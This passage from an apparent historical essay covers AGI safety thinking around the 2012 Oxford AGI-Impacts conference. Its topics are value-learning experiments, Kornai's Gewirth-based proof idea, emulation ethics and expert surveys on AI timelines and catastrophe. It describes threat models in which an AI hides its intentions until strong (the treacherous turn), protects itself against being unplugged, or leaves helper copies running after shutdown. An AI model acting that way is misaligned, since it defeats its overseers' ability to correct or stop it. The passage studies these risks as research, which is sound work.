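They rejected Hibbard's plan to have one agent learn everyone's values before another acts, partly because people with unknown values will keep being born. They also thought it unnecessary, because an infant AGI cannot plan to take over a power station if its model of the world contains no power stations. Its values and abilities can therefore develop together. But an agent whose abilities grew suddenly could form dangerous plans before anyone had taught it what was wrong with them.

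Potapov and Rodionov tested the idea on a simple simulated agent. It travelled repeatedly through ten levels of five states each, and every move earned a random reward between 0 and 1. One state on the last level was dangerous, and during training the agent received a "social" reward of −100 for the move that led out of it. The experimenters then switched off the social reward and changed all the ordinary rewards. One version of the agent carried on with ordinary rewards alone. Another kept a copy, Q′, of the values it had learned in training, and updated its new values by this rule:

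Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α × [r + (1 − γ) × m × Q′(s,a) + γ × Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Q(s,a) is the agent's estimate of the long-term reward from taking action a in state s, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. r is the ordinary reward, α sets how fast the agent learns, and γ discounts future rewards. The term containing Q′ replaces the missing teacher. The factor (1 − γ) scales a long-term total down to the size of a single reward, and m sets the weight given to the old lessons.

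The agent with the stored values avoided danger about as well as one that kept receiving the social reward:

| Environment | Bad states, social reward kept on | Bad states, switched off, no stored values | Bad states, switched off, stored values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action has one fixed result | 2.1% | 30.2% | 2.1% |
| Actions have random results | 9.2% | 78.4% | 8.9% |
| Random results, more regular layout | 3.1% | 60.0% | 2.1% |

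So the agent could remember a lesson after the teaching stopped. But the dangerous state stayed the same throughout, so the test does not show whether an agent could recognise a danger its teachers had never punished.

In the second part of the proposal, a learner without a teacher's rewards would notice another agent in its world, infer what that agent wanted, and help it. To test whether the learner could detect the other agent, Potapov and Rodionov compared the lengths of two descriptions of the learner's experience, one with a second agent and one without. The description with the second agent was longer at first because it had to specify that agent's rewards. After enough steps it became shorter than the other because it explained events that otherwise looked random.

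The learner inferred what the other agent wanted by repeating one action in a given state for a while, counting how often the world returned to that state, and then trying another action. If the other agent kept steering the world back to that state, it presumably liked what the learner did there. In the simulations, the other agent earned almost as much reward when the learner used these estimates as when the learner observed the rewards directly.

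Nothing in this method stops the learner from adopting bad values. A learner that grew up among thieves would learn to help them steal. Potapov and Rodionov assumed for the time being that the other agents had "perfect value systems", and they offered no proof of safety. Returning to a state often is also poor evidence of liking it, since commuters regularly sit in traffic they dislike. The two researchers did not know how to combine the values of agents who disagree, or what should count as an agent. They wondered whether the learner might treat the universe as an agent and adopt its values, and whether those values would be safe.

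The general approach still had supporters. Sotala and Yampolskiy reviewed the proposed responses to AGI risk and listed value learning and human-like designs as the two most promising for the long term. But somebody must choose the teachers, which raises the problem Brundage found in ethics itself.

### Gewirth's argument

András Kornai, of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, hoped to avoid that choice. He doubted that Goertzel and Pitt's plan to instil morality through carefully controlled machine learning would be reliable enough, so he looked for a guarantee in logic. We know that no machine, whatever its design or utility function, can use a ruler and compass to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. Kornai hoped to show similarly that no rational machine could escape a moral principle.

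The principle comes from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978). His principle of generic consistency tells agents to respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own. Gewirth addressed his argument to anyone who acts for a purpose and can reason, and he did not assume that this person had any moral beliefs. Its main steps are:

1. I do something voluntarily, for a purpose.
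2. I regard that purpose as good, if only in the sense that I want to achieve it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose at all.
4. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. I have a right to them, so others ought not to take them away.
6. Other agents with purposes have the same right, since I have it because I am such an agent.
7. Every agent with purposes has a right to freedom and well-being.

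Kornai pointed out that the third step resembles the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom had described.

The standard objection is that the fifth step does not follow from the fourth. A chess player needs to keep the king safe, but the opponent has no duty to leave it alone. Similarly, Omohundro's chess robot can guard its plug without believing that anyone is obliged to keep it plugged in. Its beliefs generalise only to the claim that every agent wants to protect its own freedom and well-being, and the robot can accept that claim and still kill the engineer.

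Gewirth replied that an agent who denies having the right must accept that others may take away what it cannot do without, which contradicts the fourth step. But the robot can avoid accepting this by declining to think in terms of duties and permissions at all. Kornai mentioned this "adeontic" position, which holds that there are no such rights. He noted that Gewirth had defended his conclusion against it, but Kornai did not go through the defence.

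Kornai quoted two of Gewirth's critics. E. J. Bond complained that the argument turned wickedness into a kind of intellectual incompetence. Kornai welcomed this, since it would mean that more competent machines restrained less competent ones. Kai Nielsen thought the thesis had to be wrong and that the task was to find the mistake. Kornai's answer was to translate the argument into formal logic and have a computer check it.

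That would expose any hidden gaps, but it would not settle the main dispute, because a proof checker shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises. If someone supplies "whatever an agent necessarily needs, it has a right to" as a premise, the proof may be valid, but a critic will reject the premise.

### From a proof to a limit on risk

Kornai wanted a proof because he set a very high standard of safety. He wanted AGI to be no more dangerous than the natural background rate of mass extinctions, which is five in half a billion years, or about one every 10⁸ years. He assumed a processor could perform up to 10⁵⁶ operations a year, which gives a limit of one failure in 10⁶⁴ operations. (He meant the 10⁵⁶ figure as one operation per Planck time, but that comes to about 6 × 10⁵⁰ a year, so the limit should be nearer one in 10⁵⁹.) The best physical measurements are accurate to only about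 12 digits, so he concluded that no physical barrier could be reliable enough.

Mathematicians make mistakes too, so Kornai recommended short proofs that many people can check. His model was a basic theorem about finite groups, which two people had verified by computer in two weeks using 350 lines of code. Gewirth's argument is much longer, at 380 pages in full and 60 in a later summary, all in ordinary language. Kornai also acknowledged, as Omohundro had, that radiation could corrupt the machine's memory.

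Kornai presented his proposal as a limit on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He accepted that human experience largely supports the thesis, but thought that Gewirth's argument, if free of errors, would override it for any AGI able to understand the argument. He also pointed to correlations in humans between intelligence and career choice, and between low IQ and crime. These correlations are weak evidence about the thesis, which concerns all possible minds, not just those evolution produced.

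Even a sound version of Gewirth's argument would not refute Bostrom. It would show that a rational agent must accept a duty, but concluding that the agent would act on it requires a further premise. An agent that maximises some utility function might understand the proof and give it no weight. The comparison with geometry fails because people violate one another's freedom and well-being every day, while nobody has squared a circle with ruler and compass.

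Kornai saw this problem. He called the pain of contradicting oneself "relatively mild" and observed that people give in to "I know I shouldn't, but" whenever they eat cheesecake. To solve it, he hoped somebody would prove a further theorem, that no system of logic could gain an advantage over others without also proving Gewirth's principle. Machines that accepted the principle would then be fitter than machines that did not, and would restrain the latter. He described these remarks as speculative. It is hard to see why the theorem should be true, since a machine could use every useful rule of inference and still ignore a conclusion about ethics.

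The proposal would also fail if machines did not recognise people as agents. Humans poison termites without a qualm, and a vastly superior machine might see us similarly. Kornai suggested building in an ability to recognise agents, or proving that a rational agent ought to have one. In his April 2025 slides, *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, Kornai still applied Gewirth's principle to AGI. He thought it would not be hard to turn large language models into "players" that set their own goals, and easy to detect such players because they have to declare themselves. But a language model can output "I set my own goals" whether or not it is true.

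He did not intend his bound to be tight. He wrote that it could not make an AGI less dangerous than an exceptional human, such as a new dictator.

### What we would owe an emulated mind

Kornai also doubted that a higher intelligence would look favourably on a species that lets its own members starve. Anders Sandberg asked how people should treat minds they might create through brain emulation, in which scientists would scan a brain and copy it in software, probably starting with animals. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) considered the moral status of animal emulations uncertain and proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones.

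He said in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that the question had occurred to him when he switched off his office computer one evening and realised he was deleting a neural network. He decided that the network was simpler than the bacteria he was crushing underfoot, but that a sufficiently complex one might be worth caring about.

According to BioEdge, his principle of assuming the most was to suppose that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and to treat it accordingly. A researcher who wants to pinch an emulated mouse's tail therefore needs as good a reason as for pinching a real one. Researchers can follow this rule without first solving the problem of consciousness. It rests on the premise that mistakenly sparing a piece of software does less harm than mistakenly torturing an animal. That premise is plausible for one mouse, and it is stronger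 for a program that a laboratory can copy a million times.

Sandberg's rule would constrain research. Part of the appeal of a virtual animal is that scientists could run experiments on it that would be too painful for a live one. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), an introduction to one of Sandberg's talks, suggested that such experiments may be too painful for the emulation too. *The Interests of Digital Minds* explained that British scientists already need licences for experiments on living vertebrates and must follow the "Three Rs", which call for replacing animals where possible, using fewer of them, and reducing their suffering. Under Sandberg's rule, using an emulated mouse instead of a live one does not by itself count as replacement, because the emulation counts as a mouse.

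Software makes it easier to reduce suffering because researchers could block simulated pain completely, though this would not help in studies of pain itself. Gizmodo reported that Sandberg said in a 2013 talk in New York that developing accurate emulations will probably first require tests on live animals.

The rule is least helpful where an emulation differs from its original. An early, faulty copy of a mouse brain might feel nothing, or might suffer in ways no mouse does. Death also differs for an emulation, because a laboratory can restore a saved copy. Cision's *Can software suffer?* (2014), the publisher's announcement of the paper, raised, among other questions, what happens if someone "kills" one version of an emulation and leaves others running. Chomanski (2022) focused on how vulnerable emulations would be to the people who run them.

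Human brain emulations would raise the same questions, as well as questions about safety. Sandberg thought they might massively disrupt the economy and discussed whether they could contribute to human extinction. Carl Shulman's talk at the Oxford event was called "Could We Use Untrustworthy Human Brain Emulations to Make Trustworthy Ones" (*2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available*). If an emulation has the moral status of a person, confining it, altering it or running it repeatedly to see whether it can be trusted may wrong it. Saad (2025) argued that this conflict between safety and ethical treatment extends to any AI system that deserves moral consideration, and that it would be extremely challenging to avoid both mistreating such systems and losing control of them.

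## How worried were AGI researchers, and did their engagement last?

The AGI-Impacts papers show what a few authors thought about risk, but researchers also polled audiences at three conferences: AGI-09 in Washington, the first Winter Intelligence conference in 2011, and the joint Oxford event of December 2012. In each poll, the typical respondent thought there was an even chance of human-level AI by about the middle of the century. Respondents disagreed widely about whether it would be good for people.

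### Three polls

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 people at AGI-09. The Goertzels are Ben and his father Ted, who later spoke at AGI-Impacts. All but four respondents were doing AI research. They estimated when AI would reach several milestones, including passing for human in conversation (the Turing test) and producing science worthy of a Nobel prize. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, imagining an extra $100 billion of funding changed their estimates by only a few years, though a typo made the sum $1 billion on some forms.

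The AGI-09 poll also asked how likely a strongly negative outcome would be if the first AGI to pass the test came from an open-source project, the US military or a profit-seeking company. The answers varied widely. The forms were not anonymous and went to the conference's founder, which may have affected the answers. AI Impacts pointed out that people who attend an AGI conference probably expect AGI unusually soon.

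In their 2011 poll, Sandberg and Bostrom defined human-level machine intelligence as able to replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Two of the 35 respondents thought it would never exist. Many gave high probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad consequences, so the split in the results did not come from separate groups of optimists and pessimists. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that the sample was small and self-selected, and included groups of visitors who probably shared similar views.

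About ten days after the 2012 conferences, Müller and Bostrom emailed a questionnaire to the 111 participants they had counted, and 72 replied. They also polled three other groups, as they described in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as AI able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They later wished they had made clear whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs most people do.

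The table gives the median year by which each group expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching the milestone.

| Group | Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, 21 people | Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| AGI-09, 21 people | Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |
| Winter Intelligence 2011, 35 people | Virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Oxford 2012, 72 people | Most human professions | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
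| 100 most-cited AI authors, 2013, 29 replies | Most human professions | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

The milestones and audiences differed between 2011 and 2012, so the earlier dates in 2012 do not show that anyone had become more optimistic. Comparing the last two rows is more reliable because both groups answered the same questions.

### Greater hopes and greater fears

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. They also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI. The other two groups were participants in a 2011 conference Müller had organised in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI (PT-AI), and members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence.

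| | Oxford 2012 | 100 most-cited | PT-AI | Greek association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 28% | 20% | 17% | 31% |
| On balance good | 25% | 40% | 24% | 30% |
| More or less neutral | 12% | 19% | 23% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 12% | 13% | 17% | 13% |
| Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | 24% | 8% | 18% | 6% |
| Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median) | 90% | 50% | 60% | 55% |

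The first five rows are averages. The AGI attendees, who were the people most committed to building AGI, gave existential catastrophe three times the probability that the most-cited AI authors did, but they also gave a higher probability to an extremely good outcome. The attendees put 52% on the two extremes combined, and the most-cited authors put 28%.

Their confidence in superintelligence probably explains part of this, since a machine far more capable than people could do much more good or harm than one that only matches them. It cannot explain all of it, because the PT-AI and Greek groups gave similar chances of superintelligence, 60% and 55%, yet the PT-AI group thought catastrophe three times as likely.

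The average of 24% also doesn't show how widely the attendees shared this worry. They might all have given about 24%, or a quarter of them might have been nearly certain of disaster while the rest gave it almost no chance.

### Did a risk-minded host attract worried guests?

FHI organised AGI-Impacts and hosted AGI-12, so the conferences may have attracted people who already shared FHI's concerns. But the seven people who came only for AGI-Impacts cannot account for respondents giving catastrophe a higher probability than the most-cited authors did. Even if all seven had replied and put the probability at 100%, the other 65 respondents would still have averaged about 16%, twice the figure for the most-cited authors.

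But some people may have registered for AGI-12 because of its host or the free second conference. All the participants could also have heard Bostrom's keynote on controlling superintelligence and two afternoons of talks on risk shortly before they received the questionnaire. Nobody had asked them the same questions beforehand, so there is no way to tell from the poll which views they brought to Oxford and which they formed there.

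The PT-AI results offer a partial check. PT-AI participants also knew Müller, and although many were sceptical of large claims about AI, they still gave an 18% chance of catastrophe. The other group that knew the organisers gave 24%, while the two groups that mostly did not know them gave 8% and 6%. The hosts may have influenced the answers, but the pattern could also reflect a difference between people who think about the theory of intelligence and people who work on specialised systems.

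The most-cited authors were also much less likely to reply (29%) than the AGI attendees (65%). The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had given a keynote at PT-AI, refused to answer what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents from the PT-AI and most-cited groups to reply, but only three did, too few to show what the rest thought.

Opinions about harm already varied widely in the AGI-09 results, which suggests that FHI was not the only source of the worry. Some AI researchers had been concerned decades earlier. In a poll that the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973, about half of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

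### Is a 3% chance enough?

Müller's argument that a 3% chance of catastrophe justifies research does not depend on the AGI attendees being right. On average, the most-cited authors gave an 8% chance of existential catastrophe if HLMI arrives, and their median forecast was an even chance of HLMI by 2050. Multiplying the two gives about a 4% chance of catastrophe from HLMI arriving by 2050. The calculation is crude because it combines an average with a median, but it suggests that 3% was not alarmist.

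Müller's comparison with a plane is imperfect, because a passenger who gets off avoids all of the risk, whereas research may remove only a little of the risk from AI. But even a small reduction could be worth a lot. If there is a 3% chance of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people, the expected loss is 240 million lives. Research that removed one ten-thousandth of that risk would save 24,000 lives on average, which would justify a substantial budget.

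The argument therefore holds even if the research is very ineffective, but fails if f is zero or negative. Müller's doubts about rigour in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* are a reason to take that possibility seriously. Research could do harm if it gave developers false confidence. A small chance of catastrophe is a good reason to look for useful research, but it does not show that any particular project is useful.

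*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) used a closer comparison, to a city that requires earthquake-safe buildings although an earthquake is unlikely. The city pays for protection and otherwise carries on as normal, and AI developers might likewise pay for safety research while they continue building. The comparison is imperfect, however, because engineers have seen many buildings fall and know how to strengthen them.

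### The conference's own warnings about forecasts

Two papers at AGI-Impacts dealt with prediction. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gave strong reasons to distrust dates like those in the polls. Experts judge best when a task is repetitive, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they soon learn whether they were right. Someone predicting when AGI will arrive has almost none of these advantages.

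Armstrong and his colleagues found 95 predictions that gave a timeline for AI in a collection spanning 1950 to 2012. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after the year they were made. The AGI attendees' median of 2040 was 28 years ahead, just outside that range.

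To assess an argument about AI, Armstrong and colleagues first turned it into a claim that events could prove wrong, then looked for its hidden assumptions. They also asked whether a supposed historical pattern would have survived small changes in history. They applied these methods to five famous cases:

- The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference expected significant progress on language, abstraction and self-improvement in one summer. Its organisers were leading experts with a careful plan, and they were badly wrong.
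- Dreyfus argued in 1965 that AI would struggle with ambiguity and context. He was an outsider and proved largely right, but he went too far in suggesting that digital computers were near their limits.
- John Searle's Chinese Room is a thought experiment about whether a program that manipulates symbols can understand them. Armstrong's group drew three predictions from it, including the failure of the symbolic AI of Searle's day, and judged two correct and one too early to call.
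- Ray Kurzweil made many predictions in 1999 about the world of 2009. Nine volunteers assessed them, and 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". Assessments that Kurzweil commissioned himself scored him at 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.
- Omohundro argued that AIs would develop drives to protect themselves and gain resources. Armstrong's group thought it nearly certain that they could, but found that "very likely would" needed further assumptions, since many humans do not seek power or self-improvement.

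Müller's editorial summed up the five predictions as poor, "especially the optimistic ones". The paper was less harsh. It mainly criticized overconfidence, and it called Dreyfus's analysis prescient and Kurzweil's score impressive. Its verdict on Omohundro supports treating the chess robot in his AGI-Impacts keynote as a warning about what could happen, but not as a forecast.

In the second paper, Ted Goertzel compared six applications of AI, which the Lifeboat Foundation's *The path to more general artificial intelligence* listed as heart pacemakers, socialist economic planning, computer trading, self-driving cars, surveillance and medicine. He concluded that the next period of progress would require merging narrow AI with "strong", or general, AI, as programmers moved from tools to agents that could act independently in complex settings. He expected this stage to last at least ten years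 and more probably 25. Six cases can suggest such a trend but are weak evidence for how long it will last.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Armstrong's group distinguished "grind", which enough work will finish, from "insight", which needs an unexpected idea. People can often predict how long grind will take. In his talk *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong (2012) illustrated insight by asking whether anyone could guess when somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He thought many AGI forecasters mistook insight for grind, because they extrapolated computing power and assumed that intelligence would follow. His own 80% range for AGI was 5 to 100 years.

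On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that the proof took 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The next day, independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers and found every step valid.

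The proof complicates Armstrong's distinction, because if AI can supply mathematical insight, more computing power may produce some of the ideas that he thought nobody could schedule. Claude is a general-purpose model, not a program written for number theory, which fits Ted Goertzel's forecast that progress would depend increasingly on general AI. The people polled in 2012 and 2013 expected other routes. Asked which approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 48% chose cognitive science, 40% neural networks and 36% large data sets. Among the AGI attendees, 46% chose whole brain emulation, but none of the most-cited authors did.

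A proof this important arguably meets the AGI-09 survey's standard of Nobel-quality science, although a person also worked on it. The median respondent to that survey expected an even chance of AI reaching that standard by 2045. One respondent to the 2011 poll listed several milestones that would put human-level AI within five years, including AI mathematicians as good as the best humans. But the 2012 definition of HLMI covers most professions, and success in mathematics is weak evidence of ability in nursing or plumbing. The attendees gave only a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022, so its absence by then doesn't show that their forecast was wrong.

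A much larger survey from 2023, listed by AI Impacts, drew 1,714 respondents from mainstream AI conferences and a journal. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2027, 50% by 2047 and 90% by 2186. The 50% date had been 2060 in the previous year's survey, and a shift of 13 years in one year is another reason to treat such dates cautiously. The survey also predates the mathematical results of 2026. Its 50% date is close to the 2012 medians, but its 90% date is more than a century later than the AGI attendees' 2065. When Bostrom ran his polls, he thought the respondents gave too little probability to a late arrival.

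### Safety at the AGI conferences

Most of the AGI-12 audience stayed for AGI-Impacts, but few presented work on safety. Of the 38 contributed talks in PhilEvents' programme, only Hibbard's two had safety in the title or as their evident subject. The published proceedings, listed in dblp's *AGI 2012*, contain the same two safety papers. Yet the conference's participants gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 24%.

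The count somewhat understates their interest, because AGI-Impacts was the obvious place to send a safety paper that week. Some technical papers also later proved useful to safety researchers. In "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence", for example, Orseau and Ring treated an agent as part of the world it acts on. Everitt and his co-authors listed this paper among the extensions of AIXI, along with papers on agents that modify themselves, tamper with their observations or make copies of themselves.

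Some of that work appeared at later AGI conferences. Orseau presented papers on copying agents at AGI-14, and Everitt and others presented one on self-modification at AGI-16. Copying matters for safety because an AGI might create other agents to help with its task. Everitt and colleagues warned that these helpers may carry on if the operators shut down the original AGI.

By 2018, research on AGI safety no longer depended on the AGI conferences. The same review compared research agendas from several universities and institutes and from DeepMind and OpenAI. Several of these agendas covered problems discussed at Oxford, such as specifying the right goal and keeping it through self-modification. At least one part of the AGI community, the mathematicians working on AIXI, had therefore made a lasting contribution to safety research, but this does not show that most of the people building cognitive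 architectures did the same.

### What Goertzel thought afterwards

Ben Goertzel continued to debate risk but did not accept the case for expecting disaster. In a long review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) recalled organising AGI-Impacts with Bostrom and set out how far they agreed. He accepted that superintelligence was very likely possible, that self-improving machines were a likely route to it, that people would find such machines hard to predict, and that a machine free to modify itself would probably drift from its original goals. He partly agreed that a superintelligence would end up with goals that had little to do with human values, but he did not agree that this would quite likely end the human race.

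Goertzel's main complaint was that Bostrom made possible disasters sound probable. The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible in principle, but Goertzel wanted to know which ones people would build. In 2010 he had called it plausible but unproven that a random mind would be unfriendly. Five years later he found it hard to dispute that only a small fraction of possible minds were human-friendly, but he argued that a mind people had designed and taught would not be random.

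This is a fair objection to any argument that relies on random minds. It is less effective against Omohundro's chess robot, which is dangerous even though its designers chose its goal. Goertzel replied that self-preservation might be a human idea that advanced AGIs would outgrow. He suggested that in a contest between AGIs, the winners might be those willing to create successors quite unlike themselves. The winners would still be the systems best at gaining power, so this offers people little comfort.

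Goertzel also discussed Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong. He saw no reason to think this especially likely and proposed studying it in systems below human level. Such experiments could show what encourages deception, particularly if a weak system attempted deception too early and failed, but they would show less about a system clever enough to wait.

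Goertzel continued to build AGI. *Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021) lists him as chief executive of the AI company SingularityNET and chairman of both the OpenCog Foundation and the AGI Society. In his 2024 paper on metagoals, he was still working on how to keep a self-modifying system's goals stable, but he had become less confident in his earlier solution.

### Where the others went

In January 2015 a conference in Puerto Rico brought AI researchers and industry leaders together with people worried about AI. *The Future of AI* (2015), the Future of Life Institute's booklet of attendees, lists Bostrom, Armstrong, Dewey, Ord and Sandberg from FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh had by then become executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Four people from the AGI-12 programme who did not work at FHI also attended: Hibbard, Orseau, Joscha Bach and Margaret Boden. Ben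 Goertzel was not listed, though this may reflect who was invited more than his interest.

Orseau had joined Google DeepMind in September 2014. In his booklet entry, he described his goal as a practical theory of AGI, so his move was not in itself a turn towards safety. Miles Brundage had argued at AGI-Impacts that machine ethics could not guarantee good results for society. He went into AI policy, first at FHI and then at OpenAI, where he worked from 2018 to 2024.
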